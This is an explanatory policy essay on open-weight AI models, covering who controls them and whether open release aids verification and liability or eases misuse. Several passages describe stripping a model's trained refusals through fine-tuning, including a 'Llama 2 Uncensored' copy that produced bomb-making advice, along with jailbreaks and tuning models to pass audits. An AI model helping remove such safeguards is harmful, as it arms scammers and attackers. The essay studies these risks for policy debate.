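# Open AI Models, Accountability and Liability: The Case for Transparency and the Case Against

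## What an open model is and who stands behind it

An open AI model is one whose developer lets anyone download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Well-known examples are Moonshot AI's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models, all from Chinese companies. People who download such a model can run it on their own machines, test it, alter it and pass it on without asking permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their leading models private and sell access instead.

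People disagree about whether publishing an AI model makes its developer more or less accountable. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) recounts that in mid-2026 US officials considered measures that could restrict American companies' use of Chinese open models, and that more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open release. Supporters argue that outsiders can check a published model for themselves and easily see where it came from. Opponents reply that nobody can monitor or recall it, and that so many parties may have handled it before it does harm that none of them takes responsibility. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly the developer published, who handled it afterwards and what people mean by "accountable".

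### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model is a long calculation that converts text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers called weights, and produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers process an enormous amount of text, compare the model's predictions with the actual text, and adjust the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. The weights hold what the model has learned. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them at any one step, according to *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a ranking by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis.

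A model's weights are files, and a copy works as well as the original. Anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. The largest models need a rack of expensive servers, which most people do not have. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, and those above 100 billion account for only 1%, according to the company's figures in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

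Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, and a government might do so to improve its handling of a particular language. This produces a new set of weights, which can change the model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that ordinary training examples, chosen without bad intent, can make a model less likely to refuse requests. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights.

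Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use of a model. Developers train some models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help making a nerve agent. They can also use safeguards outside the model, such as filtering requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and banning offenders' accounts. Of these safeguards, a downloaded model file includes only the trained refusals, and whoever has the file can try to remove them through further training.

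Whoever runs a model's API (application programming interface) operates the safeguards around it. An API lets customers send requests to a model that runs on another party's computers, and the weights stay on those computers. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service its developer controls. Open-weight models are also available through APIs. Artificial Analysis lists more than a dozen hosted versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, including one from the data company Databricks. Many people therefore use an open model without downloading it, and the host can filter and log their requests much as the developer of a closed model can.

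### Degrees of openness

A developer can publish its training data, training code, documentation and records as well as the model's weights. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) sorts current models by which of these their developers had released. It counts data as open if the developer publishes a large part of it, or a list of sources precise enough for others to reassemble most of it.

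| Weights | Training data | Training code | Example, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Closed | Anthropic's Claude Fable |
| Open | Closed | Closed | DeepSeek V4 |
| Open | Open | Closed | Zyphra's Zamba2 |
| Open | Closed | Open | ALIA (Spain) |
| Open | Open | Open | Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) |

Any model with downloadable weights is an open-weight model, whatever else its developer publishes. A fully open model also comes with all or most of its training data, and with its training code and records. Because most of the data is enough, Zingg and colleagues count Nvidia's Nemotron 3 as fully open, although Nvidia holds back some data that it has no right to redistribute. They found no notable model with open data or code but closed weights, and ALIA is their only example of its particular combination of open and closed components.

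Companies and newspapers tend to call all of these "open source". In software, the phrase means that anyone can read the code programmers wrote and rebuild the program from it, but nobody can rebuild a model from its weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a definition for AI that also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that definition and found that none included this account.

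Developers have several reasons to publish only the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention competition and privacy. Developers also worry about lawsuits, since training sets scraped from the internet contain copyrighted and personal material, and Zingg and colleagues point out that anyone can search a published set for their own. Some of the best data belongs to other companies, which would be unlikely to agree to its release. Publishing the weights alone also brings much of the commercial benefit of openness. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because its computers could not meet demand. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that publishing the weights could spread the model much further by letting other organisations run it on their own hardware.

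The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 lead the Artificial Analysis ranking of large models, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.AI's GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the leading open-weight models of early 2026. Fully open models, which outsiders can examine most completely, are for now seldom the most capable, and several of the projects behind them are not trying to compete. Imanol Schlag, who leads Apertus, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the model "is not about competing with frontier models". Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes a fully open release from November 2026 of five small models for studying how language models learn.

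### From developer to user

Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, argues that each party should be responsible for harm that results from the decisions it controlled. With an open-weight model, several parties make those decisions, and each sees only part of what happens. Their limited view matters almost as much as their divided control, because a party can hardly stop or report misuse it cannot see.

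The developer chooses the training data, trains and tests the model, writes the documentation and decides whether to publish. Until publication, it knows more about the model than anyone else. After that, as Tse and colleagues describe, it can no longer see what people do with their copies, notice patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. It can publish a corrected version, but only those who choose to install it will get the correction. A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited this.

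The repository stores and distributes the files. Hugging Face holds more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's autumn report. A repository decides what to show about a model's origin, which security checks to run on uploads and whether people must request access before downloading. It has records of accounts, uploads and download counts, but can't see what happens on the downloader's machine. Its checks matter because an impostor can offer a doctored copy under a familiar name. Downloaders can compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the original's, but Zingg and colleagues note that not everyone knows to do this.

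A modifier changes the weights by fine-tuning them, compressing them to fit cheaper hardware or removing the refusals, and often uploads the result for others. 凤凰网 reports that more than 170,000 models are derived from Qwen alone. Large models are also made this way. 华尔街见闻 reports, based on Hugging Face's figures, that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters released from the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. The modifier knows what it changed and can test the outcome, but it rarely has the original training data, so it has to trust the earlier work. The original developer may never learn that the new version exists.

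The product builder turns a model into something people use, such as a chatbot, a translation tool or an agent that acts on a computer. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for instance, runs an in-house translation service on Apertus, which lets it translate sensitive documents without a commercial provider. The builder decides which data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system records. In Buytaert's example of a coding agent, the model can write a command to a database, but whether the command runs depends on the permissions people have set. If anyone in an open chain has a record of the requests and answers, it is probably the builder or the host that rents the model to the builder.

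The user writes the request and decides what to do with the answer. With an open model, the same person can also take on the earlier roles by downloading the weights, fine-tuning the refusals away and running the model on a private machine. Nobody else can then see how the model is used.

With a closed model the chain is shorter, and the developer keeps most of the control. No repository distributes the weights. A customer can modify the model only through whatever fine-tuning service the developer offers, under the developer's rules. The developer decides who gets access, filters requests and answers, updates the model for everybody at once and can suspend an account. If its contracts allow, it can also log the traffic, and an investigator can later ask for those logs. The developer can therefore see what users request, but it knows much less about their purpose. Even Tse and colleagues,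 who consider monitoring an advantage of closed models, say that providers' view of actual downstream use "remains narrow".

The product builder still sets permissions and keeps logs, and the user still chooses what to ask, but neither can see the model itself. According to Zingg and colleagues, both must trust that the API serves the model the developer advertised, that the developer trained it safely and put nothing malicious into it, and that future updates will not change its behaviour. They can check only by sending requests and studying the answers. They can also lose access, as happened temporarily when the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whereas a downloaded copy of an open model keeps working.

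### What "accountability" covers

Both sides of the debate appeal to accountability, but they often mean different things by it. Tse and colleagues use the word in two compatible senses. They warn that open-weight models can spread "beyond any central point that can take accountability", so there may be nobody to hold responsible after a harm. They also credit these models with an "external accountability" that closed models lack, meaning that outsiders can check up on the developer.

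Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. The chatbot runs on a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model whose developer had announced a high score on a medical safety test. Verification means checking such a claim without relying on the developer's word. If the test is public, an outsider can download the original model and rerun it. Tracing means establishing the facts about which model and which person contributed to the harm, including whether the pharmacy ran the original or an altered version, who altered it, and what the patient typed. Liability allocation is the legal decision about who in the chain must pay.

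Succeeding at one of these tasks does not ensure success at the others. Anyone may be able to rerun the safety test even if the pharmacy kept no logs and nobody can reconstruct the conversation. Complete logs might show exactly what happened, but a court would still have to decide whether the developer, the firm that fine-tuned the model or the pharmacy is liable. The court could also order the pharmacy to pay without anyone having looked inside the model.

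The patient's lawyer would probably begin with two kinds of claim, negligence and product liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, so the patient might argue that a careful pharmacy would have tested the chatbot's advice on doses before offering it to customers. Product liability makes the makers and sellers of a defective product liable for the harm it causes, often without proof of fault. The argument is then about whether a chatbot, or the model inside it, counts as a product and whether it was defective.

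Either claim also requires proof of causation, meaning that the carelessness or defect led to the injury. Courts commonly ask whether the injury would have happened without it. For a closed model, the developer's logs may help answer that. In the pharmacy case, if the original model would have warned the patient and the fine-tuned one did not, the developer has a strong argument that the harm began with whoever fine-tuned it, who may be an anonymous user of a repository.

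## The case that open models make their developers answerable

Supporters of open models argue that outsiders who have a model's weights can catch its developer in a false claim, and that when an open model does harm, a court can work out who made which decision. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, an early draft of a law article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma similarly divide accountability into auditing AI systems and assigning responsibility for harm. They generally support open development, with reservations. In *Open-Access AI* (2024), they had already rejected the idea that open-weight models are a cure-all for accountability.

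### Catching a false claim

The verification argument has five steps:

1. A closed developer's claims about safety rest on its own word, or on tests that outsiders run through access the developer grants.
2. Anyone can test published weights without asking permission.
3. The developer cannot silently change a copy that someone else has downloaded, so other people can repeat a test on the same model.
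4. Outsiders are therefore more likely to catch a false claim about an open model than about a closed one.
5. Developers know this, so those who publish weights have more reason to make accurate claims.

Suppose a developer announces that its model warns patients about dangerous doses in 98% of test questions. To check this on a closed model, a sceptic has to open an account and send questions through the API. The developer can refuse the account, limit the number of questions or update the model halfway through. If the sceptic measures 80%, the developer can reply that the model has changed since the announcement, and nobody outside the company can check whether it has. With an open-weight model, the sceptic can publish the questions together with the hash of the model file, and a second laboratory can repeat the test on an identical copy.

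Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July, asserts the first two premises. It says that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that open ones let a broad community of researchers examine a model's behaviour and find its weaknesses. It does not claim that scrutiny makes developers more honest. Most of the letter concerns cost, competition and American leadership, and it does not mention liability.

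Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Fortune (2026) described Nvidia and Microsoft as the coalition's leaders, and the programmer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open weights. The site The State of AI points out that Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models than if everyone bought access from five providers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers many customers use to run open models, and Nobel and colleagues observe that such companies can offer a model openly and still profit from the infrastructure it needs. Google and OpenAI signed although they offer mostly closed models, while Anthropic had not signed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories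 by 3 August, including non-profits such as the Linux Foundation. Given these interests, the number of signatories is weak evidence for the premises.

Tse and colleagues expect outside researchers to find discrepancies between what a developer claims and how its model behaves, and they want regulators, civil society and downstream companies to join in the testing. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weak points, can also use the same tools on an open model as real attackers. Z.AI publishes open weights, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, a study by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports the premise about closed models. Fewer people work on a closed system, so a flaw in it can stay hidden for longer.

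Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects that if governments restricted open models, many people would turn to unapproved tools and foreign providers, where auditors can see even less. If so, open models should be compared with these alternatives as well as with well-supervised closed models. His evidence is mostly about other kinds of restriction. It includes the smuggling that followed American export controls on chips, and a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using banned public AI tools. Neither shows directly what would happen if weights became unavailable. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, and his main concern is for countries that cannot afford to train their own models.

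Even if the first three premises are true, the fourth follows only if somebody runs the tests. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026, published version) calls it an empty gesture to open up safety tools without giving outsiders the computing power to use them. A famous model will probably attract plenty of testers, but an obscure adaptation of Qwen may attract none. The argument also covers only claims that a tester can check against the weights, which leaves out much of what a developer might say about its training data.

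The earlier draft's example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, shows how much outsiders can sometimes learn without the model. Its closed design prevented outside audits for years. The news organisation ProPublica then analysed its predictions and reported racial bias, because among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly flagged a larger share of Black defendants. Later academic work found that the predictions were equally accurate across racial groups, and that a tool cannot satisfy both definitions of fairness when groups reoffend at different rates. Nobel and colleagues conclude that an open design would have started this debate much earlier. That seems right, but ProPublica needed only the predictions for its analysis, so the case is good evidence that a closed design can prevent scrutiny for years but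 weaker evidence that scrutiny requires published weights.

The last step of the argument, that a higher risk of discovery makes developers more honest, assumes that the penalties are large enough. Let *g* be what a developer gains by overstating its model's safety, *p* the chance that it is caught, and *L* what it loses if caught. For a developer that cares only about money, honesty pays when *p* × *L* is greater than *g*. If overstatement brings in $10 million and discovery costs $50 million, honesty pays once the chance of discovery exceeds one in five. If discovery costs only $5 million, even certain discovery will not deter the developer.

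Publishing the weights raises *p*, though perhaps by less than supporters hope. Nobel and colleagues warn that developers who know exactly how an audit works can tune a model to pass it without fixing the underlying problem. *L* depends on whether customers leave, regulators impose fines or courts award damages, and publication doesn't ensure any of these. The verification argument therefore works only if something else makes false claims expensive, and liability is one candidate.

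### Working out who should pay

The liability argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a copy of the model that contributed to a harm can preserve it and run it again for a court.
2. The decisions to release a model, to modify it and to build it into a product each have their own owner.
3. The developer's published warnings establish what a careful product builder should have known.
4. A court can therefore work out which decision led to the harm and hold its owner responsible.

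In the case of the pharmacy's chatbot, an expert witness could put the patient's question to both the original model and the fine-tuned version. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so a single answer proves little, but the expert can ask each model the question a thousand times. If the original recommends the dangerous dose twice and the fine-tuned version recommends it 600 times, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. The developer of a closed model could run the same experiment on an archived version, but the court would have to trust that the developer had kept the right one.

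Nobel and colleagues, one of whom sits on Microsoft's Responsible AI Committee, come close to this premise when they imagine a self-driving car that hits a Black woman in a wheelchair as she crosses a street at night. Investigators could use the training data to check whether the system had learned from enough night scenes and enough people like her, and the weights to look for signs that it gives some pedestrians low priority. The car's logs might show whether it failed to detect her, mistook her for a shadow or braked too late.

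The weights are enough to answer only some of these questions. The expert in the pharmacy case would also need records from the pharmacy or its host, and whether either of them kept such records has little to do with whether the model is open.

*Responsibility follows control* gives the fullest defence of the premise that each decision has its own owner. Buytaert draws on his experience with Drupal, software that anyone can copy and change. If someone uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website, Buytaert holds the site's owner responsible, because the owner controls what the site does. The Drupal project controls other decisions, such as how to handle a report of a security hole. Its security team keeps the report private while it prepares a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade. Buytaert co-founded Acquia, which sells services for Drupal sites, so he has a business interest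 in open code, though not obviously in AI models.

Gomes would make companies that distribute open-weight models commercially share liability for foreseeable harms. He thinks this would push them to invest in safeguards, but he accepts that it would not address misuse by people with no business to lose. R Street Institute wants to protect some developers from lawsuits through liability shields that vary with a model's risk. As Gomes describes the proposal, the makers of a low-risk educational tool would get broad protection even if a third party misused it. R Street's position therefore supports the case for answerability on testing but fits it poorly on liability, because a shield makes a developer less answerable in court.

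Published warnings have a similar effect. If the developer has documented that the model makes mistakes about doses, a pharmacy that never read the documentation will find it hard to plead ignorance, and Nobel and colleagues propose a "duty to inquire" that would oblige product builders to consult such material. This may well help the patient, but by making the pharmacy answerable. A clear warning gives the developer a better defence, and so does proof that someone else modified the model. The exception is a document showing that the developer knew of a serious danger and released the model anyway. So even if all its premises hold, the liability argument shows only that somebody in the chain is answerable, and quite often that will not be the developer.

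### Whether separate roles clarify liability

Several supporters, including Buytaert, concede that open release makes it harder to identify the responsible party. The companies behind the Microsoft letter admit that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The R Street Institute writes that often no single entity is responsible for an open system's security or ethical use, which can make the response to misuse slower and less consistent.

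Separate roles do help when one decision is plainly at fault, for instance when only the fine-tuned model gives dangerous advice. They help less when several decisions are at fault. Suppose the developer knew that fine-tuning could weaken its model's warnings about doses and published the model without saying so. An anonymous user then fine-tuned it carelessly, and the pharmacy gave patients the result without testing it. A better decision by any of the three might have prevented the injury, and knowing who made which decision does not tell a court how to divide the damages. The developer will blame the fine-tuning, and the pharmacy will blame both of the others. With a closed model, the patient would probably face only the developer and the pharmacy in court, and the developer could not so easily blame a stranger for how the model behaved.

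Having more defendants can help an injured patient. If the law lets the patient collect the full sum from any party at fault, each extra party is another possible source of payment. But each one also brings its own lawyers, experts and account of what happened, and the patient may not have the money to answer them all.

Buytaert has a reasonable reply. He argues that control shows who could still have changed the outcome, and that there may be several such people. A court that follows his principle can ask what each party in the chain could have done with the control it had, and need not find a single culprit.

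He also wants governments to set each party's duties in advance, matched to the decisions it controls, which would make the court's job easier. He once favoured a system like American drug approval but now prefers road safety as a model. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet government standards, drivers need licences, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later causes harm.

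The bar is the most useful of these comparisons because it does not control the customer's car. It is responsible because it controlled the decision to serve and could see the danger at the time. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes its weights gives up control over what happens next but remains responsible for the decision to publish. Otherwise, a developer could escape responsibility by giving up control. Nobel and colleagues fear that American law may already allow this, so that the most irreversible kind of release carries the least legal risk.

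Buytaert's two comparisons lead to different conclusions, though. The Drupal project is not responsible for a fraudulent website merely because someone built it with Drupal's code, while the bar may be responsible for a crash it took no part in. Whether an AI developer is more like Drupal or the bar depends on what it could foresee. A bartender can see that a particular customer is drunk. A developer can't see who will download its model, but it may have test results showing what the model can do if misused. Buytaert does not say how much foresight to demand for ordinary harms such as the pharmacy's. He discusses foreseeable danger mainly when he writes about catastrophes, which he would in rare cases let a government prevent by blocking a release.

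In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, the legal scholar Choi objects to treating openness as relevant to liability, and argues that the supposed immunity of open-source developers rests on a discredited theory that charities are not liable for harm they cause. Buytaert could accept most of this, since he ties responsibility to control rather than to a model's label. But Choi's argument weakens the claim that openness itself makes a developer answerable. If the same rules apply to everyone, a developer that publishes its weights is more answerable in court only where publication helps someone prove a case against it.

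The principle helps injured people least when they cannot recover damages from the party that had control. In the pharmacy case, it would put much of the blame on the user who fine-tuned the model, whom the patient cannot sue because nobody can identify them. Any compensation would then depend on whether one of the identifiable parties, such as the developer, the repository or the pharmacy, failed in a duty of its own.

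## The case that openness makes misuse easier and leaves no one to answer for it

In the pharmacy case, the patient could at least sue the pharmacy. Opponents of open release worry more about users who mean to do harm, such as a scammer, a stalker who makes fake nude images or a group that wants to grow a dangerous virus. They can run a downloaded model at home without going through a business. Even the harsher critics seldom want a complete ban on open models. Most want developers to test the most capable models before publishing them, and to answer for what they publish.

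### Misuse of a private copy

Opponents reason roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its trained refusals.
2. Filters, monitoring and account bans do not reach a copy on a private machine.
3. One person can remove the refusals and share the result with everybody else.
4. The developer cannot recall the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous.
5. Publishing a model that can help with serious harm therefore gives that help, permanently, to people whom the developer of a closed model could have refused or cut off.

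Removing an open model's refusals takes little skill. Harris (2023), a former Meta employee, reports in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* that Meta published Llama 2 with a 27-page guide to responsible use, but other people stripped out its safety features and posted "Llama 2 Uncensored" on Hugging Face. One of Harris's students at Berkeley installed it on a laptop in 15 minutes, asked how to build a bomb from household materials, and got an answer that sounded usable, though it was not fully coherent. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, says that thousands of uncensored versions of more advanced models are now on Hugging Face.

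Supporters answer that people misuse closed models too. A jailbreak, a request worded to get round a model's refusals, can work on any model, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can use the developer's own fine-tuning service to override a closed model's refusals. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. But the developer of a closed model can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, and can suspend the customer who used it. The supporters' reply shows that closed models are also unsafe, but not that they are as unsafe as open ones.

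Harris lists other things that a closed provider can do and the publisher of an open model cannot. A provider can limit how much each customer generates, while a scammer with a private copy can write personalised messages as fast as the hardware allows. The scammer can also give the model a stolen database and ask it to pick out the most vulnerable victims. Tse and colleagues add that a provider can put a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies AI output, into everything its service produces. Someone who runs the model privately can leave the watermark out, which makes it harder for social networks and fact-checkers to spot fakes.

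Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concludes in a blog post that oversight of open models will depend heavily on users being candid about what they do with them, which malicious users will not be. CSET does not take a side, and it also lists some visibility as a benefit of openness. Sites such as Hugging Face show who publishes which models and when new fine-tuned versions appear, so an overseer can follow much of a model's public spread.

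Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. This is a fair objection to worries about lone amateurs, but it does less to address Harris's main fear, which is misuse by organised groups such as intelligence agencies, criminal syndicates and terrorists. He thinks very few of them could train a highly capable model, but hundreds or even thousands could use one that somebody else had published.

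A professional team can also remove a model's refusals and post the result, so that others don't have to do this difficult work themselves. Users of the modified model would still need a powerful machine, but they could rent one. Renting from a cloud company brings back an outside party that could in principle turn them away.

### If the tools already exist

Supporters also argue that a release adds little risk when people can already get equally capable tools. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. For example, a sixth model that can explain how to write a convincing scam email probably changes nothing if five others already do.

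Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, dismisses this argument as "whataboutism" and compares it to a chemical company excusing its pollution because others have already fouled the water. The comparison is weak because each company's waste makes the water worse, whereas another copy of the same advice may not make anyone more dangerous. Atkinson's point about cost and scale is stronger. Fake photographs existed before AI, but earlier tools didn't let just anyone make thousands of realistic ones cheaply.

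The comparison with existing tools also shifts over time. Petropoulos and colleagues describe how OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, fine-tuned it for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, and released it after concluding that it was no more dangerous than other existing models. They call this a moving target, since each release becomes part of the baseline for the next developer. If a rule permitted any release that made an attack at most 5% easier than before, fifteen releases could each obey the rule and together make the attack twice as easy. The reply therefore defends a single release well but a series of releases poorly.

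### A decision that nobody can reverse

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, likewise sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Harris gives the example of GPT-4chan, which its creator trained to produce hate speech in the style of the web forum 4chan. Hugging Face eventually took it down, but by then people had downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and it was still available elsewhere.

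The same permanence is a benefit of openness. The AI Security Institute also notes that people can rely on an open model because its provider cannot change it or shut it down. A hospital that has built its records system around a model wants that reliability. If the developer could take a dangerous copy away from a criminal, it could also take a useful one away from the hospital.

Irreversibility is a reason to wait only if the developer learns something by waiting. Suppose the developer thinks there is a one in twenty chance that its model is seriously dangerous, and expects six months of supervised use through an API to reveal the danger. Let *B* be the benefit the public would get from having the weights during those six months if the model is safe, and *H* the harm the release would cause if it is not. Waiting is better when 0.05 × *H* is greater than 0.95 × *B*, that is, when the harm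 would be more than 19 times the benefit. It is easy to imagine harm on that scale from a model that might help start a pandemic, but hard to imagine it from one that is only good at writing advertisements. The calculation assumes that nobody else publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

Z.AI followed this approach with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited the risk of misuse and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

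MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, questions whether a release is as irreversible as both sides assume. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, accepts that copies spread, but argues that most people would still need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a company such as Amazon to run them, and that American law can reach both. Outlawing a dangerous model would drive it underground, where ordinary users would seldom go. This would probably reduce casual misuse, but it would do much less to stop a determined group that already had a copy and its own computers. MacCarthy also concedes that regulating facilities abroad would require international cooperation, particularly with China.

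### How far the critics would go

Harris made the broadest demands in 2023. He called for a pause on all new releases of what he terms "unsecured" AI until developers had met requirements including independent audits and safety features that bad actors could not easily remove. He also wanted a regulator with the power to block releases. Yet he has long taken part in the open-source movement, accepts that some open models pose no threat, and would let developers publish models they can show are hard to misuse.

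The Centre for Future Generations proposes conditions that become stricter as models become more capable. It suggests that some weights might in future be available only to verified users for approved purposes. At present, each developer decides for itself. Petropoulos and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable safety evaluations.

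Tse and colleagues support open release but think a developer should suspend it if a model crosses certain red lines, such as helping with biological weapons. Their chapter on risks is narrower than many critics would like, covering misuse and accidents but not loss of human control over AI, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout from the industry's campaign. In July 2026, after the Microsoft letter, Amodei, its chief executive, wrote on the company's website that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest worry is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, whether or not they publish the weights.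 His second is misuse, and he thinks open weights may carry a higher risk of it because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. But he argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would not help, since terrorists and hackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He would instead require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and use the results to judge whether open ones are more dangerous. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. They would have to be global to be effective, which he thinks is possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

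Amodei agrees with much of the Microsoft letter but rejects its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could let an attacker produce a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. In August he added that the right rules could "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

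Requiring tests for both open and closed models would burden open ones more. A tester can examine a closed model with its filters and monitoring switched on, because customers will use it that way. For an open model, Tse and colleagues want testers to assume the worst that a skilled and well-funded group could do by fine-tuning it. A closed model would therefore be more likely to pass than an equally capable open one. Harris acknowledges that developers of closed models would find his rules much easier to follow. Brookings fears that American rules penalising open models would let other countries take the lead in them.

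Anthropic would gain if its open competitors failed such a test, though Amodei denies that protecting his company has ever been his aim. His commercial interest is a reason to check his premises, as it is with the companies that signed the letter, but the difference between the two kinds of model is real regardless.

### When everyone can blame someone else

The second half of the opponents' case concerns what happens after the harm. Suppose a scammer uses a model without refusals to imitate a pensioner's grandson and steals $40,000. The pensioner looks for somebody to hold responsible:

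1. The developer says that it released a safe model and that somebody else made it dangerous.
2. The person who removed the refusals is an anonymous account on a repository.
3. The repository says that it only stored the files.
4. The police cannot find the scammer, or find one with no money.
5. The pensioner therefore recovers nothing, and nobody who could have prevented the theft has a financial reason to prevent the next one.

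Nobel and colleagues likewise write that the developer can claim to have built responsible AI while the altered model circulates, and "no one is left responsible for the resulting harm". Harris wrote in 2023 that it was "unclear at best" whether anyone was liable for wrongdoing that such models enabled. Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at Ai2, accuses open developers of readily acknowledging harms and then disclaiming all responsibility for them. Atkinson cites the researchers David Widder and Dawn Nafus, who found that AI developers regarded harm as "another person's job to address, always elsewhere".

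Widder and Nafus were writing about the AI supply chain in general, however, and people who build on closed models can pass the blame along too. A scammer might also have used a closed model through a stolen account, and would be just as hard to find or as short of money. But the developer of a closed model would have had a chance to notice the scam and stop it. If it ignored obvious signs, the pensioner would have a complaint against a company that can pay.

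The argument also depends on courts accepting the developer's excuse, which they need not do. Choi argues that openness brings no automatic immunity. Harris would hold developers liable for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and make repositories and cloud companies share the liability. In a statement on US senator Chuck Schumer's website, Arnold recommends that lawmakers consider strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for harm from the malicious use of published weights. Under either rule, the pensioner might have a solvent company to sue even if nobody found the scammer. Whether anyone can be held responsible therefore depends partly on the law, which lawmakers could change without stopping open release.

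They might still stop some of it. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), argues that the creator of a model cannot ensure that nobody uses it for harm, just as the maker of a web browser or a calculator cannot. If creators were liable, he says, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to make such tools. Howard would regulate the uses of AI in risky areas such as health care and criminal justice. That would cover the pharmacy, which offers a medical service to the public, but not the scammer, who already ignores the law against fraud.

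Lawmakers must decide whether developers should pay for the crimes of strangers in cases like the pensioner's. If they must, some will stop publishing useful models, but otherwise some victims will bear the loss themselves. Atkinson proposes a compromise that would hold open and closed models to the same standards, with a narrow exemption for genuine non-commercial research.

### Openness as a way to avoid scrutiny

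Openness can weaken accountability even when nobody commits a crime. Nobel and colleagues describe how a company can look transparent while being hard to hold accountable.

One way is to disclose only what makes the model look good, which they call "selective transparency". The developer in the pharmacy case might publish its weights and its 98% score on a medical test in English, but not its 70% score in Spanish. Anyone could discover the gap by running the Spanish questions, but someone would have to think to do it, and a developer that has published its weights may attract less suspicion than one that has published nothing.

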